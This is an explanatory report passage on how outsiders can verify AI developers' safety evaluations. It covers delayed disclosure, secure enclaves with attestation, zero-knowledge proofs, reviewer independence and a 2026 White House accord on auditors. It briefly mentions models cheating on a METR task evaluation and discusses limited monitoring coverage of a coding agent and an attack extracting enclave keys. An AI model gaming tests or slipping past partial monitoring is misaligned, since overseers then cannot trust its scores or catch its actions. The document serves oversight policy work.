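A fixed publication date is easy to enforce because anyone can see when it has passed, but the finding may still be dangerous then. Publishing after an event, such as the repair, matches the danger more closely, but the event may never happen, and the developer often decides whether it has. A developer can combine the two by publishing after the repair or after six months, whichever is sooner, unless an independent reviewer states that the finding is still dangerous. If the secrecy continues, the public then hears from someone other than the developer.

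Software researchers use both kinds of trigger, and the editors of the bird flu papers in effect used a delay too. Anthropic also closed the gap in its filters, in April 2026, before describing it in a risk report that August. In the same report, the company raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Readers had therefore relied on the lower rating for about six months.

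Delay is a bigger problem for AI models than for most software because developers replace them so quickly. If a company releases a new model every four months and withholds a finding for a year, readers will learn about a model that is three generations old.

### Secure enclaves

When a tester has secret questions and a developer has a secret model, one of them usually has to send its secret to the other to run the test. A secure enclave lets them avoid this. It is a protected area of a computer chip with encrypted memory, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

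Suppose a government institute wants to put 200 secret questions to an unreleased model. One run would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that asks the questions, marks the answers and outputs only a score. Both read the code and compute its hash.
2. The program starts inside the enclave. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
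3. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the program they agreed on.
4. The developer sends its model and the institute sends its questions, both encrypted. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test, releases a signed score and erases everything else.

The institute never has a copy of the model, and the developer never reads the questions. The score reveals very little. A test with 200 questions has 201 possible scores, so a score carries less than 8 bits of information, whereas a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 16 trillion bits.

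Because the institute can't read the transcripts, the result is harder to interpret. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and an enclave that released only one number would have hidden that dependence. Drawing out a model's full abilities is also difficult, since testers normally read its failures before they improve their prompts. Enclaves are better suited to a final, fixed test than to the exploratory work before it.

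A signed score doesn't prove that the tested model is the one the developer later released. The enclave could include a hash of the model with the score, but someone would still have to check that customers were using a model with the same hash.

Both sides also have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from leading enclaves using equipment costing less than $1,000. The risk is greater if the enclave is in the developer's own data centre, since the developer has physical access and might have a motive. A neutral site would reduce the risk, but the developer would have to send its encrypted model off-site.

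The best-known pilot was a small enclave test on GPT-2, which OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. It used public biology questions in place of secret ones. GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The pilot showed that the steps could work together, but it involved no real secrets. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time.

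### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. It lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. Here, the statement is that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test.

The developer begins by publishing two hashes, *a* for the model and *b* for the test. If W is the model, T is the test, r₁ and r₂ are random values, and *s* is the score, the developer then proves this statement:

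H(r₁ ‖ W) = a, H(r₂ ‖ T) = b, and score(W, T) = s

To make the proof, the developer's software writes each step of the calculation as an equation and combines the equations into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + x + 5. If every step is correct, two of these polynomials are identical. If any step is wrong, they differ, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. The developer has to commit to the polynomials before learning which random point the checker will use. If there are *p* possible points, the chance that a false proof passes is at most:

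d / p

With a polynomial of degree one billion and 10^76 possible points to check, the chance that a false claim passes is at most 1 in 10^67. The software also mixes in random values, so the checker learns nothing about the model or the questions from the numbers in the proof. Anyone can check the finished proof, even years later.

Whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof needs both the model and the test, so an institute would still have to show its questions to the developer. An enclave avoids this by letting each side keep its secret from the other. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when a developer has run its own private test and wants to convince the public that it reported the score correctly.

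These proofs are also slow to produce. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving 200 answers separately would take up to 50 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model 100 times larger would need up to 5,000 hours, or about seven months, on the same hardware. Using more machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total amount of computing. A test in which a model works for hours on a hacking task would produce far more text to prove.

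Even a perfect proof can't show whether the test was any good. A developer could honestly prove that its model scored 5% on a test of dangerous biology when the questions were badly written or little effort went into the prompts. It could also run ten tests and prove only the most favorable result. An outside expert could address the first problem by reading the questions and vouching for their hash before the run, but then the public would have to trust a reviewer again. Charnock and colleagues expect that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

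### Who chooses the reviewer and what a bad finding changes

All these methods depend on who does the checking and what they check, and developers usually decide both. Even METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, needs developers to invite it back, and a commercial auditor also depends on developers for its fees.

As a partial remedy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the trust had not yet done so. For that month's report, Anthropic instead had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft with access to internal documents and messages. The review took 24 minutes and included the criticism that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version.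 Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the redaction. It deserves some credit for this, though a review by the company's own model is not independent.

A reviewer also has to be free to disagree in public. METR's harsh comments on the employee survey appeared even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. In both of its 2026 reviews, METR was allowed to say that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if a veto had kept it from appearing. METR wrote that it aimed to limit future publication reviews to redactions, with no general veto. The technical methods have the same problem, because a developer can withhold a signed score or a valid proof unless it agreed in advance to publish the result.

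The response to a bad finding is the least developed part of these checks. METR's reviews use the label "critical issue" only for a disagreement that would probably change the report's main conclusion. METR has not used the label in these reviews, and the reviews do not specify anything Anthropic would have to do if it did. METR also recommended that Anthropic increase its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%, but Anthropic was free to ignore the recommendation.

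*Embedded Assessments* proposes a more definite sequence. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt, then report on its progress. Eventually, the most serious unresolved concerns would go to a government body. These steps would let outsiders see whether the review had any effect without requiring the developer to publish the confidential evidence.

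### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence". Each company promised to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test.

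The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) requires the auditor to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That is narrower than assessing whether they are adequate. If a company intends to monitor 10% of its coding agents' work and does so, the control is operating as intended, even if an outside reviewer thinks the figure should be close to 100%.

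The auditor's report goes to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. None of the four commitments requires the auditor or the company to publish the report, send it to the government or disclose what the auditor was not allowed to see. A company could still choose to publish the report. Starting in 2028, the Illinois law will require a redacted public copy of a different audit.

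Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI audits, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. The accord would not clearly forbid an auditor from helping to design a company's controls, agreeing to examine only a few of them and then issuing a favourable report. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to state in their reports what they excluded.

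Some of these gaps may close. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. Crowell & Moring report that California enacted laws in October creating a process for validating AI auditors. For now, a customer who hears that a signatory passed its audit can ask which controls the auditor tested, but the accord doesn't require the company to answer.
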